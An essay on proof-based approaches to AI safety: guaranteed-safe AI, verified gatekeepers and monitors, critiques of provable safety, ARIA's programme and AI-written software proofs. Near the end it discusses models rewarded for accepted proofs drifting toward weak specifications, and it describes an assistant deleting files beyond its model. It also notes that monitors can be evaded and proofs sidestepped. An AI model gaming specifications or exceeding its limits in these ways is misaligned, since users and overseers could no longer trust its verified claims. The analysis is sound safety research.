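The 90% and the 80% usually come from somebody's judgement, and no theorem supplies them. One defender of theorems in alignment pointed out that a proof of "if *X*, then the system is safe" is most useful when we are much more confident of *X* than we already were of the system's safety. For example, it might be easy to prove that a network is safe if its training taught it only good habits, but anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt the assumption just as much.

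### A correct proof and a dangerous network

A story from an online discussion of alignment theorems shows how an assumption can fail without anyone noticing. A team uses new mathematics about differential equations to prove that its training process will produce an AI that accepts correction. An automated checker verifies every step of the proof. But nobody on the team can program, so they have never tested whether the equations predict what happens in real training, and the system they train kills them.

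The equations describe training as a smooth path, as if each adjustment to the network were infinitely small, but real training moves in finite steps. Midway through, the network reaches a saddle point, a place like a mountain pass where the ground falls away on two sides. The smooth path goes down one side, but the real network steps across and goes down the other.

A single parameter *x* is enough to show the effect. Suppose the training error is ½*ax*², which is smallest at *x* = 0. The smooth equation is d*x*/d*t* = −*ax*, and its solution approaches 0 without changing sign. A training program with step size η replaces *x* by (1 − η*a*)*x* at each step. If η*a* is 1.5 and *x* starts at 1, the first step takes *x* to −0.5. So the theorem that *x* never changes sign holds for the equation but not for the program. If the sign of *x* later decides which side of a saddle point the network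 goes down, the equation and the program will end up in different places.

The story lists other ways the real process could differ from the proof. Computers round their numbers, stray interference can flip a bit, and a contractor might forget part of the training schedule and run it too late. A defender of theorems replied that a proof whose assumptions don't fit reality is a bad use of mathematics, and that researchers should test each result by experiment before building on it. The team in the story could easily have found the error by training a small network and comparing its path with the equations. But their proof checker gave them no reason to run this test, because it checks only whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

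### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to make such assumptions explicit. It uses the name *guaranteed safe AI* for a family of methods with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

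They define each component by what it takes in and what it gives out:

- The AI system follows a policy, which takes the history of its observations and actions and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- The world model takes a state of the world and an action. It gives a set of probability distributions over what the system will observe and which state comes next.
- The specification takes a policy and a world model and gives a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody comes to harm.
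- The verifier takes the same two inputs and calculates or estimates that number, giving a range of values. The system qualifies if the range lies within limits that people have set in advance.

For an assistant that manages files, the state might be the contents of the disk, and the specification might give the probability that no file disappears unless the user asked to delete it. If the world model leaves out junctions (folder entries that lead elsewhere on the disk), the verifier could correctly return a probability of 1 for an assistant that then deletes 48,000 files without being asked.

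The world model gives a set of distributions because some probabilities are not known exactly, such as the chance that a given pedestrian will step into the road. A car's world model could instead allow for pedestrians moving in any direction at up to 13 metres per second, faster than any sprinter has run. A pedestrian 26 metres from the car's path then needs at least two seconds to reach it, whatever they intend. Dalrymple and colleagues call for conservative models like this wherever they are feasible. However, a car using such a model must also prepare for movements that no pedestrian will make, so it may drive very slowly.

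They also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely. This is meant to relieve optimisation pressure, since a system that has already reached the maximum gains nothing by searching for more extreme plans. It doesn't fix a bad specification, and they warn that a strong planner may still exploit a measure that only roughly tracks harm.

Under one definition, an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. If an assistant deletes the only copy of a thesis and the default is that the thesis survives, the deletion is harmful. If the assistant fails to make a backup and the disk then breaks, whether that failure is harmful depends on whether the default includes a backup. People have to choose the default, and their choice can decide whether an assistant counts as harmful.

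### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component by how much safety each would provide if somebody built it successfully. The rankings do not measure how likely anyone is to succeed.

| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect, learned by machine (2) or fully audited by experts (3) | A model proved consistent with the laws of physics (4), or a specification that must hold in every possible world (5) |
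| Specification (0–7) | None, human judges' intuitions, or ordinary language interpreted by an AI | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3), or logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts (4) | Audited parts written by AI (5), comprehensive hand-written rules (6), or everything humans might want (7) |
| Verifier (0–10) | No guarantee, or various kinds of testing | Automated searches for failures, some of which would eventually cover every input | A known limit on what a finite search has missed (8), a proved bound on the chance of failure (9), or a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

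Engineers can mix levels within a single system, for example by modelling a sensor very strictly and the people around it much more loosely. Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, and most tests of AI systems fall well below that.

The argument for this high standard rests partly on a comparison with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but with better theory the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. Tests can find faults, but testers may miss some that others later find. Users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Dalrymple and colleagues still recommend a portfolio that includes testing, and they accept that other methods might also provide quantitative guarantees.

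### The claim that proof is the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had gone further in *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI*. They want software to carry a proof that it meets its specification, and hardware that won't run software without one. Similar checks would govern laboratories, factories and drones. If terrorists tried to release an engineered virus, separate checks would block the AI that designs it, the chips that run that AI, the machine that makes the DNA and the drones that spread the virus. In a talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said the aim was to make harm impossible under the laws of physics.

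Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the "only" path to controllable AGI from Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorem). Under this theorem, a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every *model* of them, which in logic means every mathematical structure in which all the axioms are true. Computers have finitely many states, so Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A powerful enough AI might find that way.

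The conclusion holds for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely, because one could in principle list and check all its states, though the list may be far too long for anyone to write. If the axioms describe the machine incompletely, a proof may be missing only because of what they leave out. For example, the axioms might specify that a program blocks unapproved deletions but leave out overwriting. Nobody could then prove that the files will survive, because the axioms also fit a computer on which the assistant can overwrite them. But the actual computer may have no overwrite command, and then the assistant has nothing to exploit.

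Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that an adversary can fake evidence but cannot prove a falsehood. A short, trusted program can check a proof regardless of who wrote it, which is a real advantage when the author is an untrusted AI. But the belief that a physical machine matches its mathematical description still rests on evidence, which an adversary can fake. Their own list of unsolved problems includes bounding the errors from treating a physical system as a computation, and proving that a device would detect every physically possible attack.

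They expect people to use neural networks to discover useful methods, have AI turn those methods into ordinary code with a proof, and deploy that code instead of a network. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI could write both code and proof from a formal specification in 82% of test cases in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These figures measure how often an AI can meet a specification that someone has already written.

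### Dickson's objections: rules for a messy world

The critic Andrew Dickson replied to both proposals in 2024. He points out that proofs concern symbols, whereas physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and society is even further from having one. Engineers verified the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but this did not guarantee that the landing would succeed, or even that the computer's transistors would work. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

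In the discussion that followed, Omohundro replied that physicists do have a complete theory of everything that happens at everyday energies, and that engineers connect it to their work through layers of simpler models. He also said that one can prove something about a system without simulating it. For example, a weight of mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k* obeys *m* d²*x*/d*t*² = −*kx*. Its total energy *E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*² never changes, because the energy's rate of change is *v*(*m* d*v*/d*t* + *kx*), which is zero. The weight can therefore never move further than √(2*E*/*k*) from its resting point, however long it swings.

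Other participants doubted that anything as complicated as a mind would have such a convenient law. One pointed out that even a highly educated person who knew only quantum field theory could not predict the forms ice takes under pressure. Engineers rely on rules they found by experiment at the larger scale, and those rules work when designers are honest. An AI that wanted a bridge to collapse could probably design one that followed all of them. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would not withstand powerful adversaries, and he considers this a reason to develop stricter rules.

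*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older worry from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a safety proof might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the unsolved parts of physics, such as quantum gravity, appear irrelevant to today's AI systems. A specification can also require a system to stay within the conditions where present theories are accurate. For the foreseeable future, our lack of rules for biology and human behaviour is a much bigger obstacle.

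Dickson argued that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, researchers could simulate at most about 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, and a human body has around 36 trillion cells. Omohundro replied that he had a simpler check in mind, in which a synthesis machine would refuse any sequence without a digital signature from an authority that had judged it safe. One could then prove properties of the machine's signature check without modelling a human body.

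That answer works well for the lock, but the people who sign still have to make the biological judgement. It also requires less than the original proposals did. Tegmark and Omohundro described design software that would produce only designs "provably safe for humans", and one example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

Indirect harm is difficult to specify even when everything involved is software. One participant imagined a program that triggers an unknown bug in a database on the internet by sending a series of innocent-looking requests. A programmer can prove that the program sends only permitted requests, but proving that it harms no other computer would require a description of every computer it might reach, including faults that nobody has found. Misinformation presents the same difficulty, since the effect of a chatbot's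 answer depends on who reads it and what they do next.

### Where the system starts

Even perfect rules would not be enough, because a prediction also depends on the starting conditions. Dickson gives the example of a Google project that mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes, and people would also have to correct errors in the map.

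Dalrymple and colleagues accept in a footnote that nobody can tell from physics alone whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells. They would infer those facts from data and allow generously for what remains unknown. This works well when a rough limit is enough. For example, an upper limit on the energy of a weight on a spring also limits how far it can move. Car designers likewise need a limit on how fast pedestrians can move, but they don't need to map pedestrians' brains. Nobody has found a similarly simple limit on how much a persuasive message can change a person's mind.

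### Guarantees that expire

Dickson expects that any guarantee about the physical world will concern a rough approximation and last only a short time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how such a guarantee weakens as the number of steps grows. If a proof covers *n* steps, and at each step the world model has at most an ε chance of going wrong given that it has been right so far, then the real system meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in 10,000, this is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. To guarantee 99% over 10,000 steps, ε must be about one in a million.

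They would therefore limit how long a system runs before someone verifies it again. Monitors would compare what happens with what the world model allows, and a simpler backup system would take over if the two did not match, since switching off the controller of a moving car is not safe. These measures are a sensible response to gradual change, such as human drivers becoming more aggressive around driverless cars. They work less well for sudden or hidden failures, because a monitor can react only to what it measures and must do so before the harm is done.

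Dickson also objects that advocates promise guarantees where engineers can offer only estimates. Defenders answered that guaranteed safe AI allows a proved limit on the probability of failure, which need not be zero. Dickson replied that for a machine that might make a deadly virus, the limit would have to be extremely close to zero to be of interest. A verifier can calculate a tiny limit, but its reliability depends on the world model. Suppose a proof limits the chance of disaster to one in a billion, but the model has a 1% chance of being badly wrong, in which case the chance of disaster is 50%. The real risk is then about one in 200.

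### Whether the proof describes this machine

A buyer can use a laptop to check a proof about a DNA synthesis machine and still not know whether the proof describes the machine they received. The manufacturer may have made a mistake, or somebody may have added a backdoor. The buyer might need to take the machine apart to find out, and giving many people such access creates new security risks. A chatbot's user is worse off, because they never see the computer that runs it. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require continuous physical inspection, and so would not give advocates what they hope for, a way for strangers to check a system with very little trust.

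Omohundro proposes building the inspection into the hardware. Sensors would detect tampering and erase the secret keys that the device needs to work, and records that nobody can alter would trace each part from the factory onwards. Phone makers already use protected chips for similar purposes, though without proofs that the chips are secure. Nobody has yet proved that a device would detect every attack, and an attacker might set off the sensors to disable the device.

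Attackers can also work below the level that the proof describes. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain memory cells so often that the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring cells. A proof that treats memory as a perfect list of ones and zeros is still valid, but it no longer describes the chip. Omohundro cites Rowhammer as a reason to extend formal models to include the electronics. It supports Dickson equally well, because engineers had relied on the simpler model for years.

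Dickson's remaining objection is about timing. He expected AI to help with proofs long before it helped with models and data, and thought that major help against serious threats would come only with superintelligence, if at all. Omohundro agreed that timing was the biggest challenge. AI has since become very good at proving theorems, where Dickson expected it to help first, but modelling biology and society remains much harder.

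### Moving the problem

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, made a related argument in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Proofs also often treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact, which can make their conclusions irrelevant. For example, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ is 1 in exact arithmetic, but a computer using the standard 64-bit floating-point format gets 0 because it rounds 10¹⁶ + 1 to 10¹⁶.

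Guaranteed safe AI can avoid this difficulty by verifying the network's proposed actions rather than its parameters. Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, since someone must still show that it matches reality. The time would be better spent directly studying what might go wrong and why.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that a world model may be much easier to understand than the AI system. The rules of chess fit on a page, for instance, but nobody can write down everything a strong chess program has learned. This is a good reason to move the problem from understanding the system to modelling its surroundings when those surroundings have simple rules. It helps little with a chatbot that talks to millions of people, because their behaviour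 is at least as complicated as the chatbot's.

They also reply, less convincingly, that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate understanding of the world, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might choose. The AI's understanding might also take a form that no human could audit.

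Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doubts that it could replace general AI systems, because explicit code is unlikely to match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Building AI only as a tool that answers questions wouldn't help much either, because a user can repeatedly ask which action to take next and carry out the answer automatically. Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to be part of a portfolio whose advocates don't promise too much.

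### ARIA changes course

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, was to be the largest test of these ideas. Dalrymple designed and led it. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper, which would check its proposals before they took effect.

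In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple, interviewed for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, and that general-purpose models would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that part into software tools for modelling and verification.

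ARIA later also dropped a planned funding round for physical applications. According to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the programme was based on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which rapid progress had proved wrong. The smaller projects already under way continued, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. It would build an open-source toolkit for large numbers of AI agents to produce verified software and designs, starting with cybersecurity. Energy, transport and medical devices might follow as the tools improve. ARIA also invited bids from teams that would attack verified systems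 to look for false assumptions that a proof checker cannot find.

ARIA cancelled the main funding round for physical applications before it began. Its stated reasons were the speed of AI progress and the poor prospects for agreement, not a failed attempt to model a power grid. These decisions are therefore not evidence that guaranteed safe AI fails in the physical world, or that the original plan would have worked. They do move the programme to software, where Dickson's objections are weakest because a program's surroundings consist largely of other software with exact rules.

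In her plan, Ammann also accepts much of what the critics said. As AI takes over the search for proofs, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people will need better tools to examine both. In the engineer's calculation, AI makes the 99.99% easy to reach and leaves people to improve the 90% and the 80%. She also lists Dickson's question about the machine on the bench among the unsolved problems, since someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in question.

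Dalrymple's favoured first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. A firewall is a program that controls which messages may enter a network. The specification might be that no message passes without a valid key. The proof would assume that the keys stay secret and that the chip follows its instructions, and engineers can investigate both assumptions. The firewall would not protect a power station if somebody tricked an operator with a valid key into sending the wrong command.

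## What machine-checked proofs have delivered, and what changes when AI writes them

A firewall is ordinary software that follows rules somebody wrote, and programmers have been proving things about such software for decades. Their experience shows how well a proof about a model of a program holds up once people run the program itself. Few people wrote such proofs because they took far more work than the programs, but AI has now greatly reduced that work.

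### How a checker accepts a proof

This program takes a whole number *x* and removes its minus sign if it has one:

```
y = x
if x < 0 then y = -x
return y
```

A specification might require that, for every whole number *x*, the result is at least 0 and equals either *x* or −*x*. Both requirements are needed, because a program that always returns 0 meets only the first, and one that always returns *x* meets only the second.

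The proof that the program meets the specification uses a logic with a rule for each kind of instruction. The rule for "if" requires two smaller proofs, one for when the condition is true and one for when it is false. If *x* is below 0, the program returns −*x*, which is positive because *x* is negative. If *x* is not below 0, the program returns *x*, which is at least 0. In both cases the result is also either *x* or −*x*, which completes the proof.

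If a proof is written in a language such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, a checker compares each step with the rule that is supposed to justify it. If the author forgets the case where *x* is not negative, the checker rejects the proof because the "if" rule requires both cases. This comparison is mechanical even when the proof took years to find, so the checker can be a small program that experts examine closely. Readers still have to check what the proof assumes. Lean, for example, lets an author add a new axiom or fill a gap with a placeholder, though it can list both on request.

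The proof above is about whole numbers of any size, but Java usually stores a whole number in 32 bits, which limits it to the range from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The lowest number has no positive counterpart, so when Java negates it, the result wraps round to the same negative number. The program then returns a negative result, although the proof contains no mistake. An author who describes 32-bit arithmetic to the proof tool will get stuck on the case where *x* is negative, and will have to change the program or exclude the lowest number. People who verify software find many of their bugs this way, when a proof that should be easy fails.

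### Twenty person-years for one kernel

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) presents the best-known proof about a program that people use. The program, seL4, is a kernel, the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. It has 8,700 lines of code in the programming language C and 600 lines of assembly code, which spells out the processor's own instructions.

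The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification defines what each request to the kernel should do. A more detailed one adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third is the C program itself. Klein and colleagues proved that the C program can do only what the detailed specification allows, and that the detailed specification allows only what the abstract one allows. It follows that the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, as long as the assumptions of the proof are true.

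Most of the work went into *invariants*, statements that must be true before and after every operation. For example, the kernel keeps lists in which each item points to the next and previous items, so going forwards one item and then back should return to the same item. This must be proved for every function, not just the few that edit the lists, because any other function could overwrite a pointer by accident. The researchers proved more than 150 invariants for the whole kernel.

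Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The 200,000-line proof took about 20, of which 9 went into reusable tools and libraries and 11 were specific to seL4. Klein and colleagues thought that proving a second kernel of the same kind would take only about 6. They also noted that, by an industry rule of thumb, a conventional security certificate for a program of this size would cost $87 million and give much less assurance.

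Before the main proof of the C code began, student projects and an adaptation to another processor had revealed 16 defects. The proof revealed another 144. Most were typing errors, misread specifications and changes made in one place but not in another. In one case, the hardware returns 255 when no interrupt is waiting, but a line of the program tested for 0. Many of these defects could have crashed the kernel or given an attacker a way in, and ordinary testing had missed them.

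Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware work correctly, and they did not verify 1,200 lines of code that run when the machine starts. They also conceded that a program proved to match its specification has every mistake the specification has. But they argued that mistakes are easier to find in the specification, because it is shorter than the program and uses simpler concepts.

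The proof assumes nothing about the programs that run on top of the kernel, which may be faulty or malicious. An AI agent that floods seL4 with malformed requests can't crash it, and nobody had to model the agent to prove that. However, if a user gives the agent permission to erase a folder, the kernel will let it.

Changing verified software also used to take a lot of work. Klein and colleagues added one simple kind of request in a day and updated the proof in less than a week. When they added interrupts and other features that affect the whole kernel, they needed one and a half to two person-years to prove everything again. AI developers change their software all the time, and few could have waited that long.

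### Looking for bugs in verified software

A compiler translates a program from a language like C into instructions for the processor. Klein and colleagues had to trust theirs. Two years later, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) gave good evidence in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* that people trust compilers too much. They built Csmith, a tool that writes random but valid C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output. When the outputs differed, at least one compiler had to be wrong, so they didn't need to know the right answer in advance.

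Over three years, researchers testing compilers reported more than 325 bugs that the developers had not known about. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced a program that gave wrong answers. One was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its stages preserve the meaning of a program. Its wrong translations came from a stage the proof did not cover. The researchers found no errors in its middle stages, where all the other compilers had them. After the unproved part was repaired, they tested the early 2011 version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong translations.

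This is strong evidence, because the testers were trying hard to find errors and their method had found them in every other compiler they tested. The comparison is slightly unfair to the other compilers, which support more features and do more to optimize programs for speed. But those differences can't easily explain why CompCert's errors were in its unproved part.

A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay in agreement even when messages arrive late or a machine fails, and its developers can easily overlook a rare order of events. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) read and tested the code of three formally verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users incorrect results.

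Software engineers discussed the study on a mailing list soon after it appeared, and Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quoted its passage about where the bugs were. They were in the specifications, the tools, and the "shim layer", a thin layer of unproved code that connects the verified part to the operating system. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, and found none, although unverified systems had many such bugs.

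MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, points out that a specification may be too weak. For example, it may leave open whether a server can carry out the same request twice. If a customer sends a payment, gets no reply and sends it again, a server that pays twice would still meet that specification. The notes also list wrong assumptions about unverified parts. For instance, a proof might assume that the operating system delivers each message complete or not at all, and the server could then fail when only part of a message arrives.

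Another engineer on the list, Jones (2017), thought the contrast with unverified systems proved little. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones wanted to know which method produces the most reliable software for the same resources, which neither study shows. If the designers of an ordinary system had put as many resources into testing and review as others put into proofs, they might have removed many of the same bugs. Proofs clearly kept errors out of the parts they covered, but in 2017 it was less clear whether they were worth the resources they took.

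### Provable security and the fall of HAWK

Cryptographers have long published proofs about their systems, most of them conditional. A typical theorem shows how to turn any method of forging signatures into a method of solving some mathematical problem. So if nobody can solve the problem in a reasonable time, nobody can forge signatures. Cryptographers call this *provable security*, although almost none of the problems used in practice have been proved hard.

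Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, two mathematicians who work on cryptography, argued in the 2000s that the name "provable security" misleads people. Some published proofs were wrong. Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof for a widely used way of preparing messages for encryption, seven years after it was published. Others then repaired the proof for the case that mattered most in practice. Other theorems were correct but too weak to support the key sizes people used. Suppose a theorem shows that any forger who needs *T* steps can be used to solve a hard problem in 2⁴⁰ × *T* steps. If the best known method of solving that problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps, the theorem excludes only forgers who need fewer than 2⁸⁸ steps, a much weaker guarantee than the advertised 128-bit security. A proof also covers only the attacks that its definition of security describes, so it may not apply to a thief who measures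 how much power a chip uses.

The theorist Oded Goldreich replied that Koblitz and Menezes had misunderstood what theoretical cryptographers do. Such proofs also have a practical use that the criticism does not undermine. A correct and reasonably tight proof lets reviewers concentrate on a single supposedly hard problem and study it for years. Otherwise, they would have to think of the many ways a forger might succeed without solving it.

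HAWK, a system for signing digital documents, was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Its public key gives the lengths of a set of arrows and the angles between them, and its secret key gives their coordinates. The arrows generate an ordinary grid of whole-number points in a thousand or more dimensions. HAWK's designers assumed that nobody could feasibly work out the coordinates from the lengths and angles. Their proof that signatures are hard to forge used a related assumption, roughly that someone who has seen many short arrows in the grid still can't find a new one.

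HAWK survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, divides the work by 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, before anyone had put it to use.

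An attack like this can succeed even when the proof is correct. The scheme is still provably secure if the underlying problem is hard, but the problem is much easier than the designers thought. A proof checker would have accepted the proof both before and after the attack. The evidence for the assumption was that capable people had looked for an attack and failed, and the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly they looked. Cryptographers can now search much more thoroughly in a week than they used to in a year, so an assumption that survives the next few years will deserve more confidence than HAWK's did.

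### Proofs for 123 libraries

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculated that seL4's proof took half a person-day for each line of the program. At that rate, proving a million-line program correct would take more than 2,000 person-years. Kleppmann argued that for most software, the bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, and users bear much of the cost of the bugs anyway. He predicted that AI would reverse this cost comparison by writing the proofs. A language model that invents a false step does no harm, because the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

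Less than a year later, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, tried this on widely used software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use for common jobs such as reading a file format. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs to see whether it crashes.

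Fuzzing a library requires a small program that passes its input to the library. The team took 239 of these programs and turned the property each one tested into a theorem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorem is that for every input under 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's core checker accepted them. The work took a few weeks.

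The proofs fill about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as seL4's. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report on the work, gives a figure of about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 processor instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. But Klein and colleagues showed that the seL4 kernel does what its specification describes in every situation, whereas most of Claude's proofs show only that a program doesn't fail in certain ways. A compression library that turned every file into an empty one could pass such a check, because it would never crash.

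Claude also found and repaired hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, some of them for years. One was in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of the memory set aside for them. Attackers often use such errors to take over a computer. These repairs are useful even to someone who distrusts the theorems, since a programmer can confirm a bug by running the program.

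For two other pieces of software, the team went beyond ruling out crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for part of the Python language and proved that it follows Python's rules. A proof can't show that those rules were written down correctly, so the team compared the new interpreter with the standard one on 1.7 million random programs. The two agreed 99.95% of the time, and the remaining cases were known exceptions. Yang and colleagues had used the same method to find errors in compilers, while the team used it to test the specification.

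The theorems cover single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, running with a fixed amount of memory on a simplified model of Linux. They don't cover programs that load other libraries while running, or faulty hardware. Most servers and personal computers don't use RISC-V, so most people who use these libraries run different machine code from the code in the proofs. The repairs were made to the libraries themselves, so they carry over to other processors, but the theorems don't.

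One great advantage of working on compiled code is that nobody has to trust the compiler. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a reason for doing the same on x86, the type of processor in most personal computers. The x86 instruction set is much harder to describe exactly than RISC-V. Yet eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Leip's team published what they believe is the first machine-checked proof about everything a complete x86 program does under Linux, so limits of this kind may not last long.

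Anthropic sells Claude, which did the work, and had an interest in a good result. That matters less for a proof than for a benchmark score, because anyone with Rocq can recheck a published proof. Anthropic published the proofs for libraries that needed no repairs, along with the specifications for those where Claude failed, and invited others to examine them. Outsiders mostly have to judge whether the model of the processor and Linux is accurate, because Rocq does not check that.

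### Reading the specification

Within a year of Kleppmann's prediction, Keles (2026) wrote in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that AI had made formal verification mainstream. People used to ask how to prove something, and now they ask what there is to prove. Keles is optimistic about the method but does not find the label "formally verified" reassuring by itself, because people use it to mean so many different things.

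Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report in *The proof is in the spec* that the head of Anthropic's Claude Code team asked a model to describe one of the company's own software packages in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, accept that the bugs were real. Writing an exact description forces the model to consider cases that a programmer skipped. But they argue that such a run doesn't yet show that the code is correct, because the model chose what to describe, what to leave out and what to prove.

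Suppose someone asks an AI for a verified backup program, and the AI writes the program, the specification and the proof. The specification requires every file in the backup to be identical to the original. A program that makes an empty backup meets this requirement, since an empty backup contains no file that differs. The checker will accept the proof, and the user will discover that the backup is empty when the disk fails. To prevent this, someone has to notice that the specification doesn't require every original file to be in the backup, and a missing requirement is harder to spot than a mistake in a written one.

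This problem could get worse as AI improves, for the reason Garrabrant gave about search. A model rewarded whenever the checker accepts a proof will do best by writing specifications that are easy to satisfy. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because training would favour weak specifications just as it favours long answers when a reward model scores them higher. People who train models to write verified software therefore need to score the specification separately or write it themselves.

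Kleppmann expected writing the specification to become the main difficulty, though he thought it vastly easier than writing a proof by hand. In seL4, the abstract specification is at least much shorter than the proof, with about 4,900 lines against 200,000. He also suggested that AI could translate between formal specifications and ordinary language, and called the risk of losing something in translation manageable. The risk does seem manageable for a backup program, where a user who reads "every original file is in the backup" can tell whether it is what they want. It is less clearly manageable for a request like "tidy up this project", because the user may not know what they want until they see the result.

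Engineers can also test a specification before they rely on it. They can write bad programs, such as the one that makes an empty backup, and check whether the specification excludes them. They can try to prove what should follow from the specification, such as that a user can restore any file they saved. Or they can compare it with a system that already works, as Claude's team did with Python. These methods can't show that the specification is complete, but each can reveal a gap in an afternoon, long before a customer runs into it.

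Some of the gaps are in the translation from program to proof tool. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes a project to prove that cryptographic Rust code was correct. One tool translated the code into Lean, a library supplied exact definitions of what the code should compute, and AI systems found the proofs. Lean checked every proof, but only against the translated code, so an error in the translating tool could mean that a theorem did not apply to the Rust program. The engineers found that, with AI doing the proving, designing specifications became a central part of their work.

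The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, examined a similar case, the verification of SP1 Hypercube. This software lets one computer convince others that it ran a program correctly without their having to rerun it. The verification established strong security properties for certain parts of the software. The foundation lists known limits and some gaps discovered only afterwards, and it recommends that people in the field describe more carefully what they have verified. Fonseca and colleagues had found much the same in 2017, when people still wrote the proofs.

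Chechik and Kang, reporting on a seminar of software researchers in September 2025, expect "specification engineering" to become an essential skill for programmers. The same shift towards specifications led ARIA to fund tools for writing and examining them.

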